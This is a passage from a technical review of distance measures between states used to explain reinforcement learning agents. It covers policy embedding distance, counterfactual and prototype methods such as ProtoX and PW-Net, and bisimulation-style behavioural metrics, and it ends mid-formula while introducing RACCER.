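A policy network converts a state into a series of vectors, one per layer, before it produces an action. The policy embedding distance between two states is the distance between the vectors that one of these layers computes for them. Measuring this distance requires only the policy network, or a second network trained to imitate it, and no knowledge of the environment's rules. Most methods use the last hidden layer. The network multiplies this layer's vector z by a matrix W and adds a vector b to get one score for each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest score or turns the scores into probabilities.

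*LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) summarises each policy in a library as a single vector, based on the features of the states the policy tends to lead to, and uses it to predict how well the policy would do at a new task. The distance between two of these vectors compares two agents, but counterfactual and prototype explanations need to compare two states within one agent, which policy embedding distance does.

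### An embedding with two numbers

Suppose the last hidden layer contains only two numbers, and the agent moves right if the first is positive and left if it is negative, regardless of the second. The states with the vectors (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) are 0.2 apart, but the agent moves in different directions. The states with the vectors (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 5) are 5 apart, but the agent moves right in both.

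This does no harm to a counterfactual for (0.1, 0), because the nearest of these states with the other action, (−0.1, 0), differs only in the number that determines the action. But it is a serious problem for a prototype explanation. With ProtoX's formula, exp(−0.05d), the similarity is 0.99 for the state where the agent moves left and only 0.78 for the other state where it moves right. Someone who asks why the agent moved right would be shown a move to the left as the closest precedent.

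The last hidden layer of a real policy network can change in many ways without affecting the action. If the layer outputs a vector of 256 numbers and there are six actions, the choice depends only on the differences between six scores, which amount to five independent numbers. The vector can therefore change in at least 251 independent directions without changing the action. These directions may still carry information, because many agents also estimate the value of the state from the same vector.

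The scale is arbitrary too. In many networks, multiplying a neuron's output by 100 and dividing the weights applied to it by 100 leaves the final scores unchanged. If the first number were rescaled this way, the agent would act exactly as before, but the two states with different actions would be 20 apart, while the two with the same action would still be 5 apart. Dividing each number by its usual variation, as supervised methods do with salaries and ages, removes the arbitrary units, but it can give the irrelevant second number as much influence as the first.

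### Maps of Atari agents

Interest in these vectors grew with the deep Q-network, or DQN, which in 2015 played 49 Atari games about as well as a professional human tester. Its developers mapped its last hidden layer with t-SNE, which plots each vector as a point on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together. On their map of Space Invaders, some screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards lay close together. Screens from human play and from the agent's play also formed overlapping groups.

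*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) used such maps to explain what agents had learned. The researchers recorded 120,000 game states, each with the 512-number vector from DQN's last hidden layer, and coloured the maps by features such as the position of the ball. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the groups of states matched the stages of a strategy in which the agent digs a tunnel at the left edge and then keeps the ball above the bricks. One group existed only because of a bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that these vectors reflect how the game works and not just the pixels.

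In Seaquest, a submarine game, states with a collected diver formed separate groups, although only a few pixels show whether the submarine has one. Those pixels matter because the player loses a life by surfacing without a diver.

A maze example in the same paper shows why a useful representation sometimes has to separate states that look alike. The agent must reach a ball and then return, so it can need opposite moves from the same cell on the way out and on the way back. Grouping the states by position mixes the two journeys. Zahavy and colleagues therefore kept the coordinates (x, y) on the way out and replaced them with (2L − x, y) on the way back, where L is the width of the maze. In a maze of width 10, the cell (3, 4) becomes (17, 4) on the way back, so the two states are 14 units apart. They chose this transformation by hand, but argue that DQN learns comparable representations by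 itself.

The maps are a less reliable guide to distance. Vamshi and Yang note that t-SNE emphasises neighbourhoods but may distort local relationships or fail to show a consistent overall structure. A wide gap between two groups on the map therefore need not mean a large policy embedding distance. When Zahavy and colleagues grouped states automatically, they added the estimated value as a third coordinate to the map's two, so their groups do not depend on the map alone. An explanation that compares two states should use the distance between their original vectors.

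### Searching for another action

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, look for a nearby vector that would lead to a different action and then draw a game screen to match. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent's network converts the screen into a vector z of 256 numbers.
2. A Wasserstein autoencoder, a separate pair of networks, compresses z into a vector w of 128 numbers. Its decoder D can turn such a vector back into a z.
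3. A search starts at w and looks for a nearby vector w′ at which the desired action a′ is likely.
4. Another network, the generator, draws the new screen.

The search tries to make this sum as small as possible:

‖w′ − w‖² + log(1 − π(D(w′), a′))

The first term is the squared distance from the starting point. The second term falls as π(D(w′), a′) rises, which is the probability of the desired action after decoding.

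The autoencoder is necessary because the space of vectors has what Olson and colleagues call holes, regions that match no realistic game situation. A search that moves freely through this space can enter a hole and produce an unrealistic screen. The autoencoder learns a more compact space in which similar vectors stay close together. The agent's average score was the same when it chose actions from vectors that had passed through the autoencoder, so the autoencoder appears to lose little of the information the agent needs.

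Ideally, the search would return the nearest w′ at which a′ is the most likely action. Minimising the sum only approximates this, because the second term keeps falling after a′ has become the most likely action. Raising the probability of a′ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers that term by 3.9. The encoder gives every vector a length of 1, so the squared distance between any two encoded states is at most 4. The sum can therefore be lower at a distant vector where a′ is almost certain than at a near one where a′ is only the most likely action.

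The generator receives the new action probabilities and 16 numbers that describe the original screen, but not w′ itself, which further weakens the link between distance and the new screen's appearance. During training, an opposing network learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the encoder that produces the numbers learns to prevent this, so the generator has to get its information about the action from the probabilities. The new screen resembles the original because the 16 numbers stay the same, and the search affects the new screen only through a few probabilities.

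The method never runs the finished screen through the agent to check its validity. This may help explain the method's low validity in Huber and colleagues' comparison with GANterfactual-RL.

#### Finding the faulty agent

Olson and colleagues tested their counterfactual screens on people who were not experts in machine learning. In the first study, 30 people played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97 and counterfactual screens 4.00. Screens from a simpler version of the method, without the autoencoder or the 16-number description, averaged 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual screens was not statistically significant, but with a gap of almost a full point and only 30 participants, that result is weak evidence that the two look equally real.

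In the second study, 60 people tried to work out which of two Space Invaders agents had a fault. Olson and colleagues had hidden the player's ship from one agent, which still scored about as well as the normal one. Participants watched a video of each agent and then studied ten counterfactuals for each, noting which objects it seemed to respond to.

Half the participants saw generated screens, and the other half saw real ones. To find a real screen, the baseline method searched 25 million recorded frames for the one with the smallest policy embedding distance from the explained state among those where the agent took a different action. The results were very different:

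| | Generated screens | Nearest real screens |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty agent after the videos | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Found the faulty agent after the explanations | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Identified the exact fault after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Guessing would identify both the faulty agent and its exact fault 12.5% of the time. The drop from 19 to 14 was not statistically significant, so the real screens may not have made people worse, but there is no sign that they helped people find the faulty agent. All 60 participants nevertheless said that the explanations were useful.

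The real screens test policy embedding distance more directly than the generated ones. Even among 25 million frames, the nearest one sometimes looked very different, with many aliens added or removed, or came from a game that had just restarted. Frames that differ only in the ship's position give the faulty agent the same input and therefore the same vector, so the nearest real frame can show the ship anywhere. A participant who sees that the ship has moved may wrongly conclude that its position affects the agent. In the generated screens for the faulty agent, the ship never moved.

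However, the study does not isolate the effect of distance. For the generated screens, Olson and colleagues chose the alternative action that required the largest change in the compressed vector, because the nearest one often changed little or nothing. For the real screens, they chose the nearest. They also adjusted the generator's training for the faulty agent to make its changes more visible. Participants relied heavily on highlights that marked the changed pixels, which are easier to read when most of the screen stays the same.

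Generated screens sometimes omit small objects such as shots, and one Seaquest screen contained two submarines, although no screen in the training data did. Olson and colleagues conclude that a picture can be useful without being perfectly realistic. Their results support this for finding a faulty agent, but a missing shot could mislead someone trying to tell whether the agent was dodging it.

### How ProtoX learns what is similar

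ProtoX, designed by Ragodos and colleagues, compares a state with prototypes without needing access to the agent's network. It trains its own encoder on recorded screens and actions, so its distances come from a model that imitates the agent.

For each frame s, the training procedure picks three others from the same episode. The frame s⁺ is close in time and has the same action, s⁻ is also close in time but has a different action, and s⁻⁻ is further away in time. If f(s) is the encoder's vector for s, the contrastive part of the training makes this sum small:

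max(0, ‖f(s) − f(s⁺)‖² − ‖f(s) − f(s⁻)‖² + m₁) + max(0, ‖f(s) − f(s⁺)‖² − ‖f(s⁻) − f(s⁻⁻)‖² + m₂)

The first part is 0 when the squared distance from s to s⁻ is larger than the squared distance from s to s⁺ by at least the margin m₁. The second is 0 when the squared distance from s⁻ to s⁻⁻ is larger than the squared distance from s to s⁺ by at least the margin m₂.

Ragodos and colleagues call the result visual similarity, but it already depends on the action. The frames just before and just after Mario begins a jump look almost the same, and the first part pushes them apart. This suits prototypes, which should support the right action, but it would make the encoder a poor tool for finding counterfactuals, because it separates states that look alike but have different actions, which are the ones a counterfactual search needs.

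#### Mario's pipe and hole

After this stage, the encoder stays fixed and ProtoX adds a linear layer with matrix A. The layer is isometric, meaning that it preserves all distances, if AᵀA equals the identity matrix I, so training includes the penalty ‖AᵀA − I‖² to keep the layer close to isometric. Other training terms pull each state towards a prototype with the same action and away from prototypes with different actions.

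Ragodos and colleagues illustrate the effect with a frame in which Mario jumps over a hole. The 30 nearest frames also showed jumps over a hole before the linear layer, but included jumps over a green pipe after it. If the penalty were exactly 0, the layer could only rotate or mirror the vectors, so the same 30 frames would still be nearest. Jumps over the pipe and the hole end up close together only because the training allows some distortion, and the weight of the penalty determines how much.

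The recordings contain the agent's actions but not the reasons for them. Several prototypes per action would make it possible to separate states such as T and Q, where the agent moves right for different reasons, but nothing in the training requires that separation.

#### Agreement with the agent

Ragodos and colleagues measured how often ProtoX chose the agent's action in 10,000 test states per game. They call this fidelity, which is unrelated to Gajcin's measure of the same name. They also tested flip points, the states where the agent's action differs from the one a step earlier. For comparison, they trained an ordinary image network, ResNet, on the same recordings without prototypes:

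| Game | ProtoX, all states | ResNet, all states | ProtoX, flip points | ResNet, flip points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| Super Mario 1-1 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| Super Mario 8-3 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

Prototypes thus lower accuracy by about three percentage points on average. The loss is larger at flip points, where the action changes and people are most likely to want an explanation. In Seaquest, ProtoX was wrong in 4% of all states and 13% of flip points. Ragodos and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

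The final models had few enough prototypes for a person to look through them all. For the first Mario level, training started with 350 prototypes. The procedure regularly replaced each one with the nearest real frame and finally merged duplicates, which left 17. The other models had between 12 and 42. However, a still frame may not show the reason for an action. In Seaquest, the agent often shot at enemies before they appeared, so some prototypes show it shooting at nothing.

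High agreement with the agent does not guarantee that ProtoX finds two states similar for the same reasons as the agent. Ragodos and colleagues trained a bad Mario agent that never jumped and always ran into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal moment with a clear stretch at the start of the level, and a map of the important pixels highlighted only the sky. They concluded that the agent looked only at the sky, but the map shows what mattered to ProtoX's similarity score. An imitator of an agent that never jumps can predict its actions without any information about enemies, so training would do little to make it represent them, even if the agent's network did. Ragodos and colleagues did not test whether any of these explanations helped people understand the agent better.

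### When scenes recur

ProtoX's training is based on the assumption that frames far apart in time are very likely to look different. This is reasonable in a Mario level that scrolls steadily to the right, but less so in Pong, where similar rallies can occur throughout a game. Zahavy and colleagues found an extreme case in Breakout. With only a few bricks left, the ball kept bouncing along a fixed path without hitting any, and the agent repeatedly visited the same states.

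If s⁻⁻ is identical to s⁻, the encoder gives both the same vector and their distance is 0. The second part of the training sum then cannot fall below m₂, whatever the encoder learns. Near repeats may do more harm, because the encoder can reduce the sum by exaggerating any small difference between them, such as the score on the screen. Zahavy and colleagues found that score pixels influenced DQN's value estimates in several games, so a network can detect such details. ProtoX might then rate two moments of the same rally as dissimilar because one came later.

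ProtoX's 95% agreement in Pong suggests that it can predict well despite the faulty premise, and the later training stages may correct some of the distances. But agreement does not measure whether repeated scenes have similar vectors. One could test this directly by collecting pairs of nearly identical frames from different parts of an episode and checking how far apart the encoder places them. The training could also skip a distant frame that looks almost the same as s⁻.

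### Prototypes inside the agent

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced PW-Net, which makes prototypes part of the agent. It keeps the agent's own encoder but replaces the final layer with a comparison to prototypes that people have chosen. For each prototype, a separate linear layer first transforms the state's vector. If the result is at distance d from the prototype, the similarity is

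log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A table of weights, also chosen by people, converts the similarities into actions.

In the two-number example, this formula would worsen the problem without the linear layers. The similarity would be about 3.26 at distance 0.2 and 0.04 at distance 5, so the state with the wrong action would count about 80 times as much as the one with the right action. A linear layer can fix this by enlarging the first number and shrinking the second to 0. PW-Net therefore learns a useful distance that the original network does not contain.

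Because PW-Net chooses the actions, its prototypes explain its own decisions rather than those of an agent it imitates, but the encoder remains as hard to understand as before. In a user study, Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net helped people judge when to trust the agent and perform better at their task than standard explanation methods or no explanation did.

*Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco) removes the need for people to choose prototypes. Its method learns a pool of prototypes that several actions can share, starting from the centres of groups of states with the same action. In the Car Racing game it scored 219, about the same as PW-Net and the original agent. Two simpler versions of PW-Net that also learned their prototypes scored only 112, so learning the prototypes was not enough by itself to match the original agent.

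In Pong, the shared version scored 13.0, compared with 11.9 for the original agent, but matched the original's action only 88% of the time. The higher score is also a sign that the new policy differs from the old one, so its prototypes may not explain what the original agent would have done in the other 12% of cases.

#### Choosing prototypes automatically

Vamshi and Yang's method keeps PW-Net's structure. To choose the prototypes, it trains a small network that converts the agent's vector into 50 numbers. For each action, it also learns a point that represents the states where the agent takes that action, and it uses the real state nearest to that point as the prototype.

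The method does not rely on straight-line distance alone. Vamshi and Yang assume that the vectors lie on a curved surface and approximate the surface around each state with a flat patch. If another state lies at a distance o from the patch and a distance p along it, the similarity is

1/(1 + o²)ᵃ · 1/(1 + p)ᵇ

with a larger than b. With a = 4 and b = 0.5, a state one unit along the patch has a similarity of 0.71, and a state one unit off it has a similarity of 0.06.

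This correction does not solve the two-number problem. Suppose the patch around (0.1, 0) runs in the direction of the second number. The state at (0.1, 5), which has the same action, then has a similarity of 0.41, lower than the 0.85 for the state at (−0.1, 0), which has the other action. A second training term is needed to separate the actions. It draws each state towards the point for its own action and away from the points for other actions. The printed formula for this term has its signs reversed, so implementing it as written would do the opposite.

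In six environments, the resulting agents earned about as much reward as the originals or slightly more. The choice of prototype made a large difference in Pong, where the average score was 15.0 with this method and −19.5 with the centres of ordinary clusters. It mattered less in two environments that had no hand-picked prototypes, where Vamshi and Yang gave PW-Net the average vector for each action and it performed about as well as their own method.

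They also showed two groups of 25 people 20 driving scenes and asked whether the car would drive safely. One group saw the prototypes and the other saw no explanation. Both gave similar ratings for ten ordinary scenes. For ten scenes with unfamiliar roads or obstacles, where the car failed, the prototype group was better at recognising the danger. This may be because an unfamiliar road looks unlike any of the prototypes. In that case the prototypes would still be useful, but choosing them would not require a sophisticated distance. Testing a group shown randomly chosen scenes instead of prototypes would help to settle this. When people rated how well each prototype represented its action, they slightly preferred those chosen by humans, except for acceleration, where the ratings were about equal.

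### The choice of layer and network

Policy embedding distance also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. *Policy Distillation* (2015) includes maps of the first and last layers of a network that plays ten Atari games. States from the same game tend to group together in both layers, but they are more spread out within each game in the last layer, probably because this layer reflects the different actions the network has to produce.

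In the grid example, P and P-dark would probably be far apart in the first layer of a network that receives pictures, because all the colours differ. The last hidden layer may give them the same vector, because the light affects neither the action nor the reward. A summary that uses distances in that layer would then avoid showing both a lit and a dark version of the same cell. These distances would not help find a striking semifactual, which needs a large visible difference, so a method for finding one would have to combine them with a distance between pictures.

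The result also depends on what the network outputs. The agent moves right in both T and Q, so a network that outputs only actions can give them the same vector. Moving right is worth 0.9 in Q but only 0.35 in T, so the vectors must differ if the network outputs accurate Q-values. Two networks can therefore produce identical behaviour but differ in which states they represent as similar.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a t-SNE map based on one agent's vectors offers no clear way to compare that agent with another. Its software instead maps the contents of the game console's memory, which have the same format for every agent. All agents can then be placed on the same map, but the map no longer reflects how any of them represents the game.

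### Close vectors and distant states

Zahavy and colleagues point out that two states with similar representations may be many transitions apart. T and Q would be an extreme case if a network gave them the same vector. Their policy embedding distance would be 0, yet the agent needs nine actions to get from T to Q and can never return. Straight-line distance between vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent the one-way door even if the network has learned about it.

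States that are close in time can also have different vectors. P and the lit cell (1,1) are one action apart, but the agent moves up in one and right in the other, so the network must give them different vectors. ProtoX deliberately pushes the vectors of such neighbours apart.

Embeddings trained on step counts contain information about reachability because their training rewards it. An ordinary policy network has to represent only what it needs to produce its output, which may not include how to get from one state to another. A method that requires a reachable counterfactual could therefore use policy embedding distance only to shortlist candidates, as with a learned temporal distance.

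## States that lead to the same rewards or actions

Whether a policy network gives P and P-dark similar vectors depends on its training. A behavioural distance, by contrast, is defined to be small when the agent goes on to collect similar rewards or take similar actions from two states, whatever the states look like.

### Bisimulation

The strictest version is bisimulation, an all-or-nothing relation that sorts states into groups. Two states in the same group are bisimilar, which means that each action brings the same immediate reward and the same probability of landing in each group next. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), the word comes from the idea that two bisimilar systems can simulate each other, so anything possible in one is possible in the other. P and P-dark are bisimilar because the light affects neither the rewards nor the moves.

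Even a slight difference stops two states from being bisimilar. For example, P and P-dark would no longer be bisimilar if the goal gave a reward of 1 in the light and 0.999 in the dark. In 2004, Ferns and colleagues therefore introduced the bisimulation metric, which measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. For each action, it adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted distance between the next states. The largest of these totals is the distance between the two states.

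This metric is very demanding because it relies on the worst action. *BATS* (2022) points out that two states can count as different only because an obviously bad action, which no competent agent would take, has different bad results in them. For example, P and T are both 11 steps from the goal. Moving four up, three right and four down leads from P to the goal, but from T it leads to (4,1), and one more move right reaches the goal at step 12. The rewards therefore differ at steps 11 and 12, and the distance between P and T is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹, or about 0.66, even though the agent would never follow this sequence from T.

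### The metric for a fixed policy

An explanation concerns what a particular agent does, so a version that follows only the agent's own policy fits better:

d(x, y) = |R(x) − R(y)| + γ · W(x′, y′)

R(x) is the expected immediate reward in x under the policy, and x′ stands for the possible next states with their probabilities. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities.

If the probabilities are heaps of earth, one on each possible next state, then W is the least work needed to turn the heaps for x into the heaps for y. The work of moving earth between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them. For example, if x always leads to A, while y leads to A three times in four and otherwise to B, a quarter of the earth has to move from A to B, so W is a quarter of d(A, B). If both next states are certain, W is the distance between them.

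The formula is circular, since d appears on both sides. One can solve it by starting with every distance at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, each round cuts the largest remaining error by at least 10%, so the distances converge to a single solution.

On the grid, the calculation reduces to comparing rewards step by step, with a reward of 0 at every step after the goal:

- P and P-dark are at distance 0, because the agent collects the same rewards at the same times.
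- P and T are also at distance 0, because both are 11 steps from the goal.
- P and Q are at distance 0.9 + 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.25. From Q the reward comes at the second step, and from P at the eleventh.

The distance between two states is at least the difference between their values under the policy. P has a value of 0.35 and Q has a value of 0.9, so their values differ by 0.55, which is less than the distance of 1.25 between them. States with the same value can still be far apart. For example, a state that gives a reward of 1 now and a state that gives a reward of 10/9 one step later have the same value, but the distance between them is 1 + 0.9 · 10/9 = 2.

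One drawback of the metric is that it adds up mismatched rewards regardless of how little their timing differs. On the grid, Q and its neighbour (4,1) receive the same reward one step apart, so their distance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Q is therefore closer to P, on the other side of the wall, than to the next cell on its own route. Discounting shrinks the differences between states far from any reward, so they all seem alike, while states just before a reward seem far apart.

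The distance of 0 between P and T is a more serious problem for explanations because the agent goes up in one state and right in the other. A prototype method using this distance could present a move right as a perfect precedent for a move up.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) argue in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that comparing rewards can be too strict as well as too loose. Suppose two two-step tasks require the same actions, but one gives a reward of 1 per correct action and the other gives 3. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the two starting states is 2 + 0.9 · 2 = 3.8. The distance from the start of the first task to the second step of the other is 2 + 0.9 · 1 = 2.9, even though that step requires a different action.

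Their policy similarity metric replaces the difference in rewards with the difference between the policy's choices:

d(x, y) = D(π(x), π(y)) + γ · W(x′, y′)

When the actions are discrete, D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities in the two states. If the policy is deterministic, D is 0 when it takes the same action in both states and 1 otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues mainly use the best policy for each task, because they want agents to learn good behaviour. They also define a version for any policy, which is needed to explain an agent that makes mistakes.

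P and T are now at distance 1. Their first actions differ, but both lead to (2,2), and everything is the same from there. P and P-dark stay at distance 0. T and Q share their first action, but the agent goes up after T and right again after Q, so their distance is at least 0.9. The metric therefore separates moving right towards the door from moving right towards the goal, a distinction that ProtoX's training does not require.

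#### The jumping task

Agarwal and colleagues tested the metric on a game in which a block moves to the right and must jump at a precise distance from an obstacle. The obstacle has 26 possible positions and the floor has 11 possible heights, which makes 286 tasks. They trained the agent on 18 of these tasks and tested it on the other 268.

The game gives a reward of 1 per step and a bonus at the end, so a successful agent collects the same rewards in the same order wherever the obstacle is. The reward-based metric therefore matches states that are equally far from the start, even if the agent should jump in one and keep moving in the other. The policy similarity metric matches states that are equally far from the obstacle.

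In one arrangement of the training tasks, an agent trained on randomly altered images solved 51% of the new tasks. Also training it to represent states according to the policy similarity metric raised this to 87%, while a method based on the reward-based metric lowered it to 41%. The results also depended on how the network learned the distances, and with a simpler technique that trained it to reproduce each policy similarity distance exactly, the agent solved only 17.5%. A good definition of similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's vectors will reflect it.

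In a variant where the agent had to jump over red obstacles but hit green ones, the right action depended on colour, and the policy similarity metric reflected this. Randomly altering the images, however, taught the agent to ignore colour. A behavioural distance can therefore ignore the light in the grid but still respond to colour when it affects the right action, without anyone specifying which features are relevant.

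The metric also has a guarantee that suits prototypes. If an agent in a new task copies the best action from the nearest state in a known task, its total discounted disagreement with the best policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance from the starting state to its match. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 19, so the guarantee is informative only for distances below about 0.53. The reward-based metric has no such guarantee.

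### MICo and learning from samples

Computing these distances exactly takes a lot of work, and finding the cheapest way to move the probabilities accounts for much of it. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, avoid this step. They draw the two next states independently and use the average distance between them. An agent can then learn the distance from pairs of recorded transitions. If x gave reward r and led to x′, and y gave reward q and led to y′, the estimate for x and y moves a little towards

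|r − q| + γ · (current estimate for x′ and y′)

The time to compute MICo exactly grows with the fourth power of the number of states. For the original bisimulation metric, it grows with the fifth power, multiplied by the number of actions. On a grid with 50 states and five actions, that is a factor of 250. MICo still guarantees, for any policy, that the values of two states differ by no more than the distance between them.

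A drawback of MICo is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose x leads to A 90% of the time and to B otherwise, z always leads to A, all immediate rewards are equal, and nothing after A or B is random. Two next states drawn independently from x differ 18% of the time, but one drawn from x and one from z differ only 10% of the time. MICo therefore places x closer to z than to itself. Castro and colleagues correct for this by subtracting half of each state's distance to itself, but the corrected distance can be smaller than the difference in the states' values. On the grid, where nothing is random, MICo gives the same results as the fixed-policy metric.

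### Analogous situations that may be out of reach

All these distances are small between states that play the same part in the agent's task, even if the agent cannot get quickly from one to the other. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this property to group state-goal pairs that pose equivalent tasks. In the jumping game, states with different obstacle positions can be at distance 0 even though no action moves the obstacle. If the grid had a separate copy with no passage between the two, every cell would be at distance 0 from its counterpart, but the temporal distance between them would be infinite.

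This is an advantage for prototypes, because a stored scene is meant to be a precedent and the agent isn't expected to reach it. With a deterministic policy, a policy similarity distance below 1 also guarantees that the agent takes the same action in both states.

This kind of similarity also helps with semifactuals, although a method still needs a distance between pictures to find a striking one. For P-dark, the policy similarity metric supports a stronger statement than usual, that even with the light off, the agent would have done the same now and at every later step.

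A summary of behaviour could use either metric to remove repeats, but the rewards and the policy can both leave out something that people care about. Suppose a driving agent earns no penalty for passing close to pedestrians and never reacts to them. A street with a pedestrian and the same street without one are then at distance 0, and the summary may drop the scene with the pedestrian, which a viewer would most want to see. Showing the two scenes together as a semifactual would reveal that the agent ignores pedestrians.

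These distances are least suitable for counterfactuals. With a deterministic policy, every valid counterfactual state has a policy similarity distance of at least 1 from the explained state. For P, the nearest valid states are T and its dark version, both at distance 1, because the agent's behaviour differs there for only one step. The cell at the door gives a more useful answer, but its distance is at least 5.2 because the metric compares actions step by step, and the agent does much the same from there as from P, but four steps earlier. A small distance is also not evidence that one state can be reached from the other.

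### Criticisms from 2025

The fixed-policy metric averages the rewards in each state before comparing them. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hide differences in behaviour. In one state of its example, the agent takes actions a₀ and a₁ equally often, with rewards of 0 and 1. In another, it takes a₀ and a₂ equally often, with the same rewards. The average reward is ½ in both states, and the metric puts them at distance 0 although the agent's policy differs between them.

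Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the rewards for every pair of actions and averaging the differences. In the example, half of the pairs differ by 1, so the reward term becomes ½. This is only a limited improvement, because comparing the first state with itself also gives ½. The term depends on how much the rewards vary, not on which actions the agent takes. The policy similarity metric handles this case better because its action term is ½ between the two states and 0 between a state and itself.

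They also object to the fixed weights for immediate rewards and later differences, and let the weights change during training. This may help an agent learn, and the revised metric led to better policies in their tests on simulated robots. But if the metric were used for explanations, the most similar state could change because of a weight chosen to improve training.

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five methods that learn behavioural distances in 370 combinations of tasks and distractions, such as videos playing behind a simulated robot. Training a separate network only to reproduce the distances helped only marginally in filtering out distractions. The best method on tasks without images owed much of its success to learning to predict the next state and keeping the vectors at a standard length.

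The fixed-policy metric can distinguish states by irrelevant details even when the policy is optimal. Suppose two routes have the same value but give rewards at different times, and the agent takes one in the light and the other in the dark. The metric then separates the lit and dark states. This is a defect when teaching an agent to ignore the light, but an advantage when explaining this agent, because the light does influence what it does.

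Another of their criticisms matters more for explanations. The metric is supposed to describe the current policy, but the methods learn it from stored rewards that earlier versions of the agent collected. A learned distance may therefore partly describe behaviour the agent no longer shows.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) covers comparisons between states in two different environments, such as two levels of a game. The original bisimulation metric compares states only within one environment, and researchers had extended it to two without proving that it still behaved like a distance. Tao and colleagues prove counterparts of symmetry and the triangle inequality for the extended version.

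### Different metrics, different neighbours

In the jumping task, two behavioural metrics can match the same state to different states. Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, found a similar disagreement between the bisimulation metric and the distances in a network's hidden layer. They trained a deep Q-network on a 3×3 grid with an added irrelevant feature that had five possible values. During training, they measured how closely the hidden-layer distances followed the bisimulation metric over all actions. The match improved at first, but then the network increasingly grouped states by their Q-values and moved away from the metric, which it never matched exactly. Policy embedding distance in a trained agent is therefore a poor substitute for the bisimulation metric.

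*State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Pavse and Hanna, 2023) compares metrics for the distance between state-action pairs. Other metrics grouped pairs whose values differed under the policy being evaluated, so no single value could be right for the whole group. The paper's own metric follows that policy and limits how much Q-values differ within a group.

The choice between comparing rewards and comparing actions does not always affect performance. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) reports similar results for reward-based and policy-based versions after correcting for errors in the estimates. But agents can score equally well with representations that give a state different nearest neighbours, so the choice could still change which states an explanation shows to a person.

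### Use in explanations

Researchers developed these metrics mainly to help agents learn and cope with new situations. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) classifies methods based on them as ways to shape an agent's internal representation. Work in this direction continues with *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), on exploration, and *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), on distractions. Outside learning efficiency, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) applies the metrics to fairness. It reduces the distance between members of different groups, for instance in lending, so that the groups have similar long-term outcomes.

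No published work appears to have used a bisimulation or policy similarity metric to choose the comparison state in an explanation and then tested the result on people. The closest proposal is *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for determining after an accident whether an agent acted as if it intended the outcome. The method compares the agent's probability of causing the event with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. If the recorded episode leaves the question open, the method also examines similar episodes, such as one in which a pedestrian was visible earlier.

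An expert can suggest these episodes, or a program can vary features that an expert has marked as important. Alternatively, any possible episode can be accepted if it leads to the same event and each of its states lies within a chosen distance of the corresponding recorded state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest using bisimulation distances if no other distance is available. They warn that these distances take a lot of computation and that users will find it hard to see why two states are a given distance apart. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) repeats the suggestion and the warning.

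*ATA* (2025) uses a simpler behavioural grouping, in which the agent takes the same action in every state of a group. In its user study, this helped people predict the agent's actions 35.7% more accurately on average. The grouping considers only the current action, so it would put T and Q together. The result does not show whether people would also benefit from a distance that accounts for the whole future.

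A method could make such a distance easier to understand by showing what happens next in both states. For P and T, a viewer would see that the first moves differ and the rest of the route to the goal is the same.

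## Do explanations chosen by reachability help?

Researchers have already tested an explanation method based on reachability on people, but not one based on behavioural distances. Gajcin and Dusparic's RACCER accepts a comparison state only if it has found a sequence of actions that leads there. They compared it with Huber and colleagues' GANterfactual-RL, which generates comparison states without using the environment's transitions.

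### Growing a tree of actions

RACCER searches through sequences of actions rather than through states, because temporal distance, fidelity and stochastic certainty all depend on the route. The original version, RACCER-HTS, is a heuristic tree search. In Gajcin's thesis it gives each sequence the loss

L = α · TD + β · (1 − F) + γ · (1 − St)

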